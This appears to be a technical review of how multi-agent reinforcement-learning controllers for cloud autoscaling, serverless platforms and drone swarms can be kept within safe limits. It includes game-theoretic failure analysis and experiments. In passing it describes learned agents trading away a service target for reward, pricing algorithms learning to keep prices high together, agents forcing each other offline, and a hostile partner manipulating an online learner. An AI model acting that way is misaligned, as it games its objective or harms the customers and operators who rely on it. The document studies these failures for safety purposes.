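# Keeping self-adapting multi-agent learning systems within safe bounds in operation

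## Learning agents in a shared system and the limits placed on them

A multi-agent learning system is a computer system in which several programs each observe part of their environment, choose actions, and improve their choices with experience. One setting for these systems is cloud platforms, where a provider rents out computing capacity on shared machines. Somebody or something has to decide, minute by minute, how much capacity each customer's software gets, which machine it runs on, and how hard the cooling works. Engineers have mostly written the rules for these decisions by hand, but researchers and some companies have tried programs that learn instead. Unlike written rules, a program that keeps learning may behave differently next month than it did in testing. When several run on the same machines, each one's changes also disturb the others. Operators need to know whether they can keep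 such a group within safe limits, and how much human supervision that takes.

### An autoscaler that learns

An online shop might run its checkout as several identical copies spread over a few machines. An autoscaler is a controller that adds or removes computing capacity as demand changes, in this case by starting and stopping copies. Customers wait if there are too few copies, and the shop pays for idle machines if there are too many. Kubernetes, the most widely deployed software for running services this way, comes with an autoscaler that starts more copies when the existing copies' processors are busier than a set threshold, such as 50 percent. Someone has to choose that threshold for each service and may have to adjust it when the service changes.

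A learning autoscaler is an agent, a program that observes a system and chooses actions in it. Its policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. Reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error so that the agent earns more of a numerical reward. In *AWARE* (2023), Qiu, Mao and colleagues built a system around such an agent for Kubernetes. At each step the agent observes a state, which includes how busy the processors and memory are, how the load is changing and how well the service is meeting its target. The agent changes the number of copies of the service, or the processor time and memory that each copy may use. It then receives a reward and observes the new state. The agent tries to maximise the sum of future rewards, with each reward counting slightly less the later it comes.

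The target is a service-level objective, which states how well a service must perform. In one example from Qiu and colleagues, 99 percent of requests must finish within 100 milliseconds. Operators like to phrase targets this way because tail latency, the response time of the slowest requests (often the slowest 1 percent), can be very high even when the average is acceptable.

Their reward, a formula they took over from an earlier autoscaler, adds up two things that the operator wants:

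r = α · n · P + (1 − α) · (U₁ + … + Uₙ)

Here n is the number of resources, each U is the share of one resource in use, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. P is 1 when the service meets its objective. When responses are too slow, P is the target time divided by the measured time. Suppose α is 0.5, the target is 100 milliseconds, and the resources are processor and memory. Five copies of the service respond in 100 milliseconds with both resources 60 percent busy, which gives a reward of 1.60. Four copies respond in 110 milliseconds with both resources 75 percent busy, which gives a reward of about 1.66, so the agent will learn to run four copies and miss the target.

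Those figures are invented, but real systems face the same trade-off, so a limit cannot be just another term in the reward. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, call it a "category error" to encode an objective that the system must meet as a quantity it can trade off against others.

An agent can also perform badly while it is still learning by trial and error. Qiu and colleagues found that in the first 100 training episodes, their agent missed about 56 times as many objectives as Kubernetes' ordinary rules, which missed five. The agent needed around 400 episodes to overtake the rules. When they moved a trained agent to a different application, its reward fell by 45.6 percent on average and it needed some 230 more episodes to recover.

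### A second agent on the same machines

Now put the shop's search page on the same machines and give it a learning autoscaler of its own. This is multi-agent reinforcement learning: reinforcement learning by several agents whose actions affect one another. The usual mathematical model for it is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, define by five elements:

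- a number of agents, N
- a set of states, S
- a set of actions Aᵢ for each agent i
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N), which gives the probability that the system moves from state s to state s′ when the agents take the actions a₁ to a_N
- a reward function Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, a_N, s′) for each agent i

The Markov decision process, the model for a single agent, differs from the game only in having one action instead of a joint action, which lists what every agent does at one moment. The agents usually move simultaneously, so neither autoscaler can wait to see what the other does. If each autoscaler can add a copy, remove one or do nothing, there are nine joint actions. With N agents and ten options each, there are 10 to the power N, which soon becomes too many to explore as N grows.

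Suppose the checkout agent learned that four copies of its service are enough at moderate load, at a time when search was running three copies. The search agent then finds that it gets a higher reward with six. The two services compete for the same processors, so four copies of checkout now respond too slowly. What the checkout agent learned is out of date, but demand for checkout has not changed, and if the agent cannot observe what search is doing, the state looks the same as before.

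An agent's environment is non-stationary when it keeps changing, in this case because another agent is learning. Maisonhaute and colleagues give rock-paper-scissors as a minimal example. Paper is the right answer to an opponent who always plays rock, but it stops being right once the opponent learns. Changing demand also makes the environment non-stationary, but unlike a neighbouring agent, a holiday rush does not respond to the autoscaler's decisions. When checkout reacts by adding copies, it changes the conditions under which search is learning, and search may adjust again.

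*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) notes that a Markov game, unlike a single-agent problem, has no single best policy, because each agent's best response depends on what the others do. The standard proofs that learning converges also assume a stationary environment, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that these proofs fail when other agents update.

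It also becomes harder to tell which agent is responsible for a result. Suppose the operator gives both autoscalers the same reward, based on the whole shop's performance. If the checkout autoscaler makes a bad change just as the search autoscaler makes a good one, and the shared reward rises, the checkout autoscaler's learning algorithm reinforces the bad change.

### Frozen, retrained or learning online

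Learning systems differ in when they learn. In the simplest arrangement, engineers train a policy before deployment, in a simulator or on recorded data, and then freeze it. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this "train-then-fix" and consider it the norm for reinforcement learning in practice.

A frozen policy gradually becomes outdated, so many operators retrain at intervals. Performance then declines slowly between retrainings and jumps at each one. Alibaba retrains DeepStock, which decides how much stock to order for its Tmall shopping platform, roughly every six weeks on the latest ninety days of data, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026). Qiu and colleagues' system instead resumes training whenever recent rewards become too low or too erratic.

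The remaining possibility is online learning, in which the policy changes while the system is in use. Every ten seconds, the ride-hailing company DiDi updates its estimates of what a driver in each location is worth. Lyft introduced online learning for matching drivers with riders in 2021, after long trials that alternated between policies on live traffic. Its engineers, whom Behdin and colleagues quote, admitted that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".

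The line between retraining and online learning is blurry. Behdin and colleagues count the code-completion tool Cursor Tab as a continual learner because its developers release a new version every one and a half to two hours, trained on the suggestions programmers have just accepted. This could also be called very fast retraining. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) separates learning within a deployment from learning between deployments, but says the two can overlap. Whether anyone tests the new policy before the system uses it probably matters most for safety.

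The best argument for freezing a policy is that engineers can test it at length and list the ways it fails before deploying it. Behdin and colleagues reply that the world changes anyway, so a fixed policy either degrades or needs people to intervene, and both carry risks. Their reply shows that a frozen policy does not stay safe indefinitely, but not that an untested policy is safer. The case for freezing is weaker in a shared system. If the operator freezes the checkout agent, the search agent still learns, and the checkout agent was tested with a search agent that behaved in a particular way. The operator would have to freeze every agent to remove this source of change.

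### What a safe bound is

A safe bound is a stated limit on the system's condition or the agents' actions that must not be crossed. For example, a cloud operator might require that 99 percent of requests finish within 100 milliseconds, that no site draw more power than its supply can carry, that a tenth of machines stay free in case others fail, and that the monthly bill stay under a set amount.

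These are different kinds of promise. The bill is a total, so an expensive Monday is fine if Tuesday is cheap. The response-time target tolerates one slow request in a hundred. The power limit tolerates nothing, and *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (2026) lists the need to satisfy it at all times among the obstacles to using reinforcement learning there. The most common formula in research is the forgiving kind. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write it as

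maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect, J_c(π) is the total it can expect of some separately measured cost, and d is the limit. "Expect" means on average over many runs. A policy can satisfy the formula and still have a terrible hour, which is tolerable for a budget and useless for a circuit breaker.

A bound can apply to one agent or to the whole system, and keeping each agent within its own bound does not guarantee that the system stays within its bound. Suppose checkout and search share ten spare processor cores and the operator lets each autoscaler claim at most seven. Both can obey and still request fourteen between them. The operator could lower each cap to five, which is safe, but then checkout may run short while search leaves some of its cores idle. Response times are harder to divide than cores, since one service may slow down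 because of what another is doing to the memory they share, and no fixed allowance of slowness per agent captures that. Kushwaha and colleagues use collisions between robots to show that many limits concern the joint action, and they note that nobody has a general method for splitting such limits into limits for each agent that provably keep the system safe.

### Where an operator can set a bound

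There are five places to put one.

1. The training objective: in constrained learning, designers train the agent to maximise reward subject to a limit on a separately measured cost, as in the formula above.
2. A filter on actions: software inspects each action before it takes effect and replaces a dangerous one, and a shield is a filter computed from a model of the system that blocks actions which could lead to a forbidden state.
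3. A safeguard with a fallback: a check outside the learned policy stops or replaces its decisions when something goes wrong and switches to simple, conservative behaviour, such as Kubernetes' ordinary autoscaling rules.
4. The agent's permissions: the operator restricts what the agent is able to change at all, as Hamzeh and Vahdatian (2026), in *MAS-H²*, do when a top-level policy fixes the type of machine and the minimum number of copies for the planning agents below it (which forecast demand rather than learn by reinforcement).
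5. A person who can overrule it: a human supervisor cancels an action or takes control away from the agent.

Each kind of limit has a drawback. Limits in the training objective often hold only once training has finished, and the agent may break them during training. A filter requires a definition of what is dangerous in advance, usually from a model, and a filter that is too strict makes the agent overly cautious. Permissions are easy to apply and robust, and designers can set them so that existing safeguards still work. For example, the agent in *Learning to Remember* (2026) never sets the number of copies itself. It adjusts the usage target for Kubernetes' own autoscaler and the rate at which requests may enter, so Kubernetes' built-in protections stay in place. However, any check that covers only one agent will miss the fourteen cores.

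### Where learning agents are in use in 2026

The confirmed uses of reinforcement learning are narrower than the research literature suggests. Rawat finds it used in recommendations, notifications, advertising bids, ride dispatch, stock ordering and video compression, nearly always at a handful of very large companies. The learner typically controls one small part of an existing system. At DiDi, a conventional matching algorithm still assigns drivers every two seconds, and learning supplies only some of the numbers it uses. Driver income rose by about 1.3 percent in a two-week test, which is a typical gain and worthwhile at DiDi's scale.

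Cooling is at an earlier stage. Rawat lists it as a field trial at two commercial sites, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment.

Leaving aside language-model operators, cloud services are still run mostly by hand-tuned rules, which reinforcement learning has not displaced at scale, as Khilji and colleagues report. Kubernetes' default autoscalers still react when usage crosses a manually chosen threshold, and *VERA* (2026) gives this as a reason for trying to learn the policy instead. Researchers have proposed many learned replacements but still test many of them in simulation, which, as *ScaleBench* (2026) observes, often leaves out the complications of running a real cluster.

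## How learners fail together in small games

Two learning agents can fail together in games simple enough to work out on paper. These games have no measurement noise, no delays and no changes in demand, so any failure comes from the learning. Researchers have studied some of them since the 1990s and still test new methods on them.

### Cycling

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a point from the second if the choices match and loses a point to the second if they differ. The same conflict can arise in a cloud. Suppose a reporting job runs faster on the same machine as the checkout service because it reads checkout's files, but checkout runs slower when it shares a machine. The job learns to move to checkout's machine, and checkout learns to move away from the job.

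The game has one Nash equilibrium, which is a combination of policies where no player can do better by changing only its own. Here both players choose heads half the time. Let x be the amount by which the first player's probability of heads exceeds one half, and y the same for the second player. The first player wins 4xy on average and the second wins −4xy. So the first gains by raising x whenever y is positive, and the second gains by lowering y whenever x is positive. If both adjust in proportion to the slope of their own winnings, with a step size η that absorbs the factor of 4, then

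x becomes x + ηy, and y becomes y − ηx.

The squared distance from equilibrium was x² + y². After one step it is

(x + ηy)² + (y − ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

because the terms in xy cancel. Each player moves in the direction that improves its own winnings, and every step takes the pair further from equilibrium. With η = 0.1 the squared distance grows by 1 percent a step, so the distance doubles in about 140 steps, while the pair circles the equilibrium once every 63. A pair that starts one percentage point off will reach the limits of the game, where a probability hits 0 or 1, after roughly 800 steps. The distance then stops growing but the cycling continues, with each player swinging between always heads and always tails. Smaller steps only delay this. At η = 0.01 the distance takes nearly 14,000 steps to double.

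Over a long run each player still chooses heads half the time, so a monthly average would look like perfect equilibrium play. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) lists results in which learners with good guarantees on their average behaviour diverge, cycle or become chaotic from one step to the next. Such guarantees therefore don't keep a system under a power limit at every step.

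The extra-gradient method stops the cycling in this game. Milionis and colleagues include it among the methods that provably converge when one player's gain is the other's loss. Both players work out a trial step, measure the slope at the point it would take them to, and then use that slope to move from where they started. The same algebra now gives a factor of 1 − η² + η⁴, so with η = 0.1 the distance halves in about 140 steps instead of doubling. Both players have to use the method, and the guarantee does not extend to games in general. Learners on a real serverless cloud platform have also failed to settle.

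An agent could instead try to predict what the other will do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* describes two obstacles. The agent's records come from policies that the other has since changed, and the other agent is also predicting, so each must guess what the other guesses. The paper proposes that agents exchange their source code. Neural networks with millions of parameters are impractical for other agents to interpret, so language models write the policies as ordinary programs. Exchanging code removes the guesswork, but only among agents whose owners are willing to share it.

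### Poor coordination

Agents that share a goal can also do badly. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, introduced the climbing game, in which two players choose one of three actions each and both receive the same reward:

| | b₀ | b₁ | b₂ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| a₁ | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.7 |
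| a₂ | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.7 |

The best joint action is a₀ with b₀, which has a payoff of 11. The players do not know the payoffs and start by trying actions at random. The last column shows player A's average payoff for each action while B is still choosing at random. Action a₀ appears to lose 6.3 on average, because B fails to match it two thirds of the time and the result is −30 one third of the time. B's averages are −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. Both players therefore move towards their third action, a₂ with b₂, and receive 5.

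In the run that Claus and Boutilier plotted, the players then moved part of the way toward the best outcome. While A kept playing a₂, B discovered that b₁ yields 6 instead of 5. A then found that a₁ yields 7 against b₁. They stayed there because either player would do worse by changing alone. From there, a₀ becomes A's best choice only if B plays b₀ more than about 77 percent of the time, and B has no reason to start playing it.

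Claus and Boutilier argued that such learners will almost surely settle at some equilibrium if they keep trying every action but explore less and less. They could not guarantee that it would be the best one. Exploring less helps the players settle, but it also makes them slow to leave a bad equilibrium. Claus and Boutilier doubted that the guarantee would be much use in practice for complicated games.

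Claus and Boutilier also tested learners that saw each other's actions and estimated a value for every joint action, but these did only slightly better on a simple coordination task. Their estimates identified the best joint action, yet each agent still chose by expected value given its partner's past behaviour. The pair did better when the agents favoured actions with a high possible reward. A second game had two equally good joint actions worth 10, a safe one worth 2, and a penalty of 10 if each agent played its part of a different good one. Ordinary learners sometimes ended up with the safe 2. Pure optimism also failed, because the agents did not coordinate on the same good joint action. Optimism weighted by the chance that the partner would match reached 10 every time.

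Newer algorithms still have this problem, which researchers now call relative overgeneralisation. QMIX and VDN, two standard methods, train agents as a team by combining their separate values into one team value. In *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), both found the best joint action in an easy matrix game but settled on worse ones when mismatches carried a penalty. All the standard methods in *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) were likewise much less successful once miscoordination was penalised, but the paper's own method, which models how one agent's action depends on another's, still performed well.

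A central controller that picks the joint action could avoid the mismatch, but it has to know which joint actions are good. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) tested this with predators chasing prey on a grid. Choosing the joint action that seemed best helped on a five-by-five grid with faster prey, where the team had tried most combinations, but slowed the predators on an eight-by-eight grid, where untried combinations looked better than they were. Garrido-Merchán (2026) also points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that if several joint actions are equally good, a central plan has the right value, but separate learners still do not know which one the others will pick.

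Success at coordination is not always welcome either, since pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high together.

### Overuse of a shared resource

In a commons, each agent gains by taking more, but all of them lose when the resource runs out. Suppose an apple left on a tree leads to four more apples later, which twelve agents share equally. An agent then gets a whole apple by eating it now but only a third of an apple by leaving it.

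*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes two early DeepMind experiments on how learners fail together. Both used deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks estimate the value of each action. In the first, two independent learners shared a small grid world where each apple was worth one point and grew back after a delay. An agent could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent for a while. Firing earned no points directly. The agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce and much less when apples were plentiful. In the second, two wolves earned more if both were near the prey when it was caught, and they learned to hunt together more as this bonus rose. Larger networks made the agents more aggressive in the apple game and more cooperative in the wolf game.

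In *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Model of Common-Pool Resource Appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017), twelve agents harvested apples whose regrowth depended on how many apples remained nearby. A patch that the agents stripped never grew back. For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents wandered about and harvested badly, which left the stock healthy. Then they became good at harvesting and emptied the patches early in each episode, so everyone's rewards fell. After about 1,500 episodes, rewards began to recover because the agents had learned to keep one another away from the apples with their beams.

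The order of these events should worry operators. A trial that stopped after 900 episodes would have shown a healthy commons, and the damage came from the agents getting better at their task. The recovery is little comfort because few operators want services that protect shared capacity by forcing each other offline.

In later work, *Inequity Aversion Improves Cooperation in Intertemporal Social Dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) reduced an agent's reward when its earnings differed from the others'. In a harvesting game, agents that lost reward for falling behind learned to punish those that took too much, which preserved the stock. This method changes every agent's training objective, so it suits a system with a single designer. Groups of language models have also struggled to manage shared resources such as a fishing lake. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues,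 2024), even the best model of the time sustained the resource in fewer than 54 percent of runs.

### Idle, faulty and hostile partners

A shared reward can teach an agent to do nothing. Suppose two agents each receive 1 whenever a job gets done, minus 0.1 for every agent that works on it. Once the first agent does the job every time, help from the second only lowers the reward from 0.9 to 0.8, so the second learns to idle. This is efficient while the first agent works, but if it fails, the second may never have learned the job. Idling can also start by accident, if an agent's early, unskilled attempts get in a skilled partner's way and lower the reward for both.

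Noise also makes learning harder in large teams. Suppose each agent's action either adds 1 to the team's reward or subtracts 1 from it, and the other agents act at random. An agent's choice then changes the reward by 2. The random part of the reward has a standard deviation of 1 with one partner and about 10 with 99 partners, so an agent in the larger team needs about a hundred times as many trials to learn which action is better.

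One remedy is to reward each agent with the difference between the team's reward and a baseline, which is what the team would have received had that agent taken a default action. In the example with 100 agents, this removes the noise entirely. However, estimating the baseline requires a model of the system or many more experiments. Garrido-Merchán matches this kind of baseline to a payment rule in auction theory that charges each bidder for its effect on the others.

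Partners can also malfunction. Suppose the two players in the climbing game have reached the best joint action, and B then starts slipping to b₁ one time in ten. The average reward drops from 11 to 6.9, slightly less than a reliable pair gets at the inferior equilibrium. If B slips more than about 23 percent of the time, A does better by switching from a₀ to a₂. This switch may hide the fault, because it partly restores the reward while B is still broken. It also leaves A with the wrong policy once B is repaired.

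A hostile partner can do more damage than one that slips at random. It can play b₀ until A has settled on a₀, then switch to b₁, so that A loses 30 points each time until it relearns. The partner may be able to repeat this later. An attacker can look for weaknesses in a frozen policy, but with an online learner it can also change the policy by controlling what the agent experiences. If A gives up on cooperation, the highest payoff it can guarantee with a single fixed action is 0, the minimum for a₂.

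### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Extra-gradient learning stopped the cycling in matching pennies, but *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves that, in one specific sense, no rule can bring players to a Nash equilibrium in every game. The theorem covers rules that determine the players' next probabilities from their current ones, without randomness or sudden jumps, and that keep players where they are at any Nash equilibrium.

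The theorem's definition of convergence requires a continuous function V that assigns each combination of policies a number between 0 and 1. V must decrease along the players' path whenever they are not at an equilibrium, and it must have the same value at all equilibria that connect to one another. The theorem states that there is a game for which no rule of this kind converges, whether the players move continuously or in steps.

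The game has two players with three actions each, and its equilibria form a closed loop. If some function V always decreased during learning until the players reached that loop, the learning rules that the theorem allows could shrink the space of all policy combinations into a thin band around it. The band has a hole through the middle, but the full space has none, and these rules cannot create a hole by shrinking. So no such V exists.

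The theorem is narrower than the 2023 paper's informal description of it as a failure to reach equilibrium from certain starting points. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, points out that the theorem applies only to the strictest of several definitions of convergence. Under weaker definitions, a trivial rule works in every game from every starting point: choose one equilibrium and walk straight towards it. The walk may pass from one point of the loop to another, which the strict definition forbids.

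Loops of equilibria are also rare, because they occur only in degenerate games, which depend on exact numerical coincidences among the payoffs. Almost all games are nondegenerate, and Milionis and colleagues show that in these the straight walk meets even the strict definition. They also leave room for random rules, since players who keep jumping to random policies will eventually land close to an equilibrium, though it may take exponentially long. The theorem covers learners with memory only under further assumptions.

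Settling for an approximate equilibrium does not avoid the problem if the learning rule also leaves play unchanged at every approximate equilibrium. The theorem then applies to a whole range of games, not just those with special payoffs. This holds for errors of up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1, according to the calculations in the 2022 version.

To use the straight walk, someone must first find the equilibrium, and computer scientists believe no efficient method can do this for all games. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that the same obstacle blocks every convergent rule in which each step is quick to compute, even if the rule may take exponentially many steps. They proved this for the straight walk, but the general conjecture is open, and they give reasons to think the usual style of proof will not settle it.

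*From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* proposes that learners that miss Nash equilibrium reach a set of states to which the system keeps returning, allowing for arbitrarily small nudges. The matching-pennies cycle is an example. No-regret learners do about as well in the long run as if they had picked the best single action in advance. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues cite the standard result that these learners' play, averaged over time, approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, where no player would gain on average by committing to one action beforehand. Czechowski and Piliouras (2023) give conditions under which the players' average total payoff is at least as good as at a Nash equilibrium.

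Convergence is the wrong test for someone running a shared system, who can't use the theorem to predict whether the system will cross a safe bound. The climbing players converged, but to a payoff of 7 instead of 11. Agents that strip a commons may also be at an equilibrium, if no single agent would gain by holding back. Conversely, two autoscalers that never settle do no harm if they only alternate between four and five copies.

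### Proofs that learning stays bounded

Other researchers try to prove only that learning agents stay within limits. One established approach has the agents learn at different speeds. If one process learns much more slowly than another, researchers can treat the slow one as fixed while they analyze the fast one, then analyze the slow one as if the fast one had already settled. The classical proofs cover two processes and require the ratio of the slower speed to the faster one to approach zero over time.

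*Bounded Coupled AI Learning Dynamics in Tri-Hierarchical Drone Swarms* (Bychkov, 2026) extends the idea to three kinds of learning that run at fixed speeds. Every 20 milliseconds, each drone adjusts its own controller by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between artificial neurons that are active together. Every two seconds, multi-agent reinforcement learning updates the policy that coordinates the swarm. Every 20 seconds, a third process adjusts the settings of the learning rules themselves. The coordinating policy depends on a summary of each drone's controller, so its inputs change even when the outside world stays the same.

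The most useful result is a bound on how far the coordinating policy's inputs can drift between its updates. Bychkov caps each fast adjustment at 0.0001. A hundred of them fit between two updates of the coordinating policy, so a controller can move by at most 0.01 in that time. If the summary changes at most five times as much as the controller, the coordinating policy's inputs drift by at most 0.05. Without the cap, the bound would be 1.05. Engineers could bound drift in other systems the same way, by limiting how far each policy may move between its neighbours' updates.

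Bychkov also bounds the swarm's total loss, at all times, relative to the best possible performance. For swarms of 10, 30 and 100 drones, the bounds are 47.2, 75.1 and 129.3, against optimal totals of 100, 300 and 1,000. These figures are unsound. The calculation for ten drones allows the coordinating policy's probabilities to shift by 2.05 on a measure that cannot exceed 1. It also sets the largest reward per step at 1 and counts ten steps, so the total rewards of any two policies could differ by at most 20, and a bound of 47.2 is uninformative. The optimum of 100 assumes a team reward of up to ten per step, which would raise the bound to 472.

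A deeper gap in the argument is that none of the proof's conditions require the policy to be any good. The proof limits only how much learning disturbs the policy. With all learning switched off, the formula guarantees a loss of at most 3, even for a policy that sends every drone the wrong way. The theorem can at best limit the harm that continued learning adds to a swarm that already works well.

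Even that result depends on demanding assumptions. Small changes in the inputs must never cause large changes in behaviour. This excludes any agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value, because it switches completely to another action as soon as that action's estimate becomes the highest. The three speeds must stay far apart, but two teams' autoscalers will probably learn at similar speeds. The slowest process must never take a step longer than the distance to the nearest violation of a condition, so something has to keep measuring that distance. The proof also relies on a comparison with an imaginary swarm whose environment is fixed, and Bychkov assumes without proof that this comparison is valid. The analysis leaves out communication delays and hostile interference, and Bychkov has not yet tested it in simulation or in flight.

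One guarantee in the paper requires almost none of this, because the connections that control a drone's response to danger do not learn and the learning parts cannot alter them. The response therefore stays exactly as the engineers designed it. Whether it is adequate depends on whether they recognised the dangerous situations in advance.

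## Many learners on one serverless cloud platform

Serverless computing lets customers run code in the cloud without choosing machines. A customer submits a function, a short piece of code such as one that resizes an image, and the provider runs it whenever a request arrives. Each function runs in containers, which are isolated compartments on a shared server. The provider decides how many containers to start, how much memory each may use and what share of the processor it gets.

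Qiu, Mao and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *SIMPPO* that commercial providers then promised that functions would be available but not how fast they would respond. Giving each function its own learning agent looked like a way to change that. An agent could find its own settings without hand-tuned thresholds, and it would have plenty of experience to learn from because the same decisions recur all day. A single agent for the whole platform would have to search every combination of the functions' actions. Qiu and colleagues ruled that out because one server may host hundreds of functions. Their agent for one function needs only about 5,000 parameters.

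### Agents that trained alone

They tested the idea on OpenWhisk, an open-source serverless platform, using four worker machines with 28 processor cores each. They ran twelve functions, including ones that found prime numbers, compressed images and searched graphs. Request rates came partly from two weeks of records from Microsoft's Azure Functions service. They drew a new rate at random at each step, so the load was realistic in size but had no daily pattern. Each function had to finish 99 percent of its requests within a time limit 15 percent longer than it needed when it had the platform to itself.

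At each step, an agent could change its function's processor share, memory limit or number of containers. Its reward combined speed and resource use, much like the autoscaler formula given earlier, minus a penalty for impossible actions and for switching back and forth between actions. The agents learned using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far a policy can move in one update.

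An agent alone on the platform settled after about 300 episodes. Compared with ENSURE, a rule-based autoscaler for OpenWhisk, it had similar tail latency but kept the processors about 24 percent busier. When the researchers loosened ENSURE's threshold until both used the processors equally, the agent's tail latency was lower by a factor of at least 1.6.

When all twelve trained agents then ran together, tail latency was 2.2 to 4.8 times as long as when each function ran alone. Each agent had learned how the platform responds when it is otherwise empty. The policies were frozen during this test, so further learning did not cause the slowdown.

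Agents can conflict over processor shares, which OpenWhisk treats as weights. A container with 512 of a server's 1,024 shares gets half the processor when all containers are busy. Suppose its agent adds 256 shares to reach 60 percent. If a neighbour adds 512 at the same moment, the container ends up with 43 percent, less than it started with. Qiu and colleagues saw tail latency increase up to 14-fold in such conflicts.

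Crowding alone would slow any function somewhat, but it does not explain a factor of 4.8. In a later test with 27 functions on the platform, ENSURE's tail latency was only 27 to 33 percent higher than that of a learning agent with the platform to itself. The learning agents did better than the rules when each ran alone, but far worse than the rules when they shared the platform.

Training the agents together, with each still ignoring the others, also failed. The agent for the prime-number function earned 55.9 percent less reward than it had alone, and its results varied more. Neither it nor the other agents had settled by the end of a training run that was more than long enough for a lone agent. Qiu and colleagues conclude that such agents cannot converge, though the experiment shows only that they had not done so after roughly 1,200 episodes. They attribute this to each agent continually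 adapting to the others, as in matching pennies, where the players' strategies cycle.

An earlier workshop paper by Qiu, Mao and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning for Resource Management in Multi-tenant Serverless Platforms*, found slowdowns of up to 4.6 times with only five functions. This is weaker confirmation than it seems because the later paper may reuse some of the earlier measurements. Both papers report the same 55.9 percent drop, once for five agents and once for twelve.

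### Summarising the neighbours

The remedy, SIMPPO, keeps one agent per function but trains the agents jointly and gives each a summary of the rest. From one agent's point of view, all the others merge into a single "virtual agent". The summary contains:

- the total processor and memory limits of the other functions
- the total changes their agents have just made to container sizes and to the number of containers
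- how well the other functions are meeting their objectives, on average
- how busy their resources are, on average

The summary also includes standard deviations, which show how much the other agents differ. Totals and averages take up the same space for five neighbours as for a hundred, so an agent's neural network can keep the same structure when the number of neighbours changes. The summary goes into the agent's value network, which estimates how good the present situation is and guides training. The policy network, which picks the action, keeps its single-agent design. Every agent receives the same reward, the average over all functions.

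Choosing what goes into the summary took expert judgement. When the researchers replaced their selection with a plain average of everything the agents measure, the slowdown relative to a lone agent became 2.6 to 9.7 times larger. Some of the human effort that used to go into setting thresholds now goes into designing the summary.

When a customer adds a function, a coordinator creates an agent for it and adds its figures to every agent's summary. The new agent starts with a copy of a network trained on similar functions, grouped by whether they mainly use processor time, use memory, or move data. The existing agents keep training from their current state. In the main experiment, the first twelve agents settled after about 500 episodes, or two hours. Adding five more cut the average reward by 16.6 percent, and the group took about 300 episodes, or 1.2 hours, to recover. Without the copied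 networks, recovery took about twice as long.

With 27 functions sharing the platform, tail latency under SIMPPO was at most 9.2 percent longer than under lone agents. On a larger cluster in IBM's cloud, it differed by less than 1.9 percent between 20 and 110 functions. The researchers added processors and memory in proportion to the functions, so they tested the method with more agents but not with fewer resources per function.

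Adding new functions also seemed to cause less disruption in larger groups. Adding ten functions to a group of 20 cut the average reward by 42.7 percent, while adding ten to a group of 110 cut it by 14.9 percent. Qiu and colleagues credit the summary, which becomes more accurate as each agent's influence shrinks. But part of the improvement comes from averaging over a larger group. Ten new agents make up a third of a group of 30 and a twelfth of a group of 120, so their early mistakes lower the average less even if the other agents handle the disruption no better.

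The averaged reward also leaves individual customers exposed to slow service. In this system, when a function takes twice its target time, its own reward falls by 0.15. Averaged over 27 functions, the loss is under 0.006, which the other 26 can offset by each using less than two percentage points more of their processor allowance. SIMPPO sets no limit on how slow any one function may become. Nothing guarantees that the agents will converge, and an unachievable objective may prevent it.

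A more ordinary problem is that customers keep adding and removing functions. After such a change, the agents took up to 1.8 hours to recover and made worse decisions in the meantime. If something changes every hour, they might never finish recovering. For platforms like this and for high-stakes applications, Qiu and colleagues suggest using ordinary rules and keeping learning offline. SIMPPO also needs a provider that can see every function's measurements, so it does not suit clouds where customers manage their own machines and cannot see into one another's.

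### A proof for infinitely many agents

SIMPPO borrowed its summary from mean-field theory, which physicists use to replace the forces of many particles with one average force. Mao, Qiu and colleagues took the theory further and proved a convergence result in *A Mean-Field Game Approach to Cloud Resource Management with Function Approximation* (NeurIPS 2022).

They assume infinitely many identical agents, so that no single one affects the rest. A distribution μ, which gives the share of agents in each state, then describes the whole population. An equilibrium is a policy π and a distribution μ such that π is the best policy for an agent facing μ, and μ results when everyone follows π. Agents also earn a small bonus for acting randomly, which encourages them to explore. The algorithm adjusts the policy quickly and lets the population change slowly, the same separation of speeds that Bychkov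 used for drones.

The guaranteed convergence is slow. Apart from errors in estimating and representing the policy, the distance to equilibrium shrinks with the fifth root of the number of iterations, so halving it takes 32 times as many iterations. The guarantee also applies to the average of all the policies used during the run, which can hide swings like those in matching pennies.

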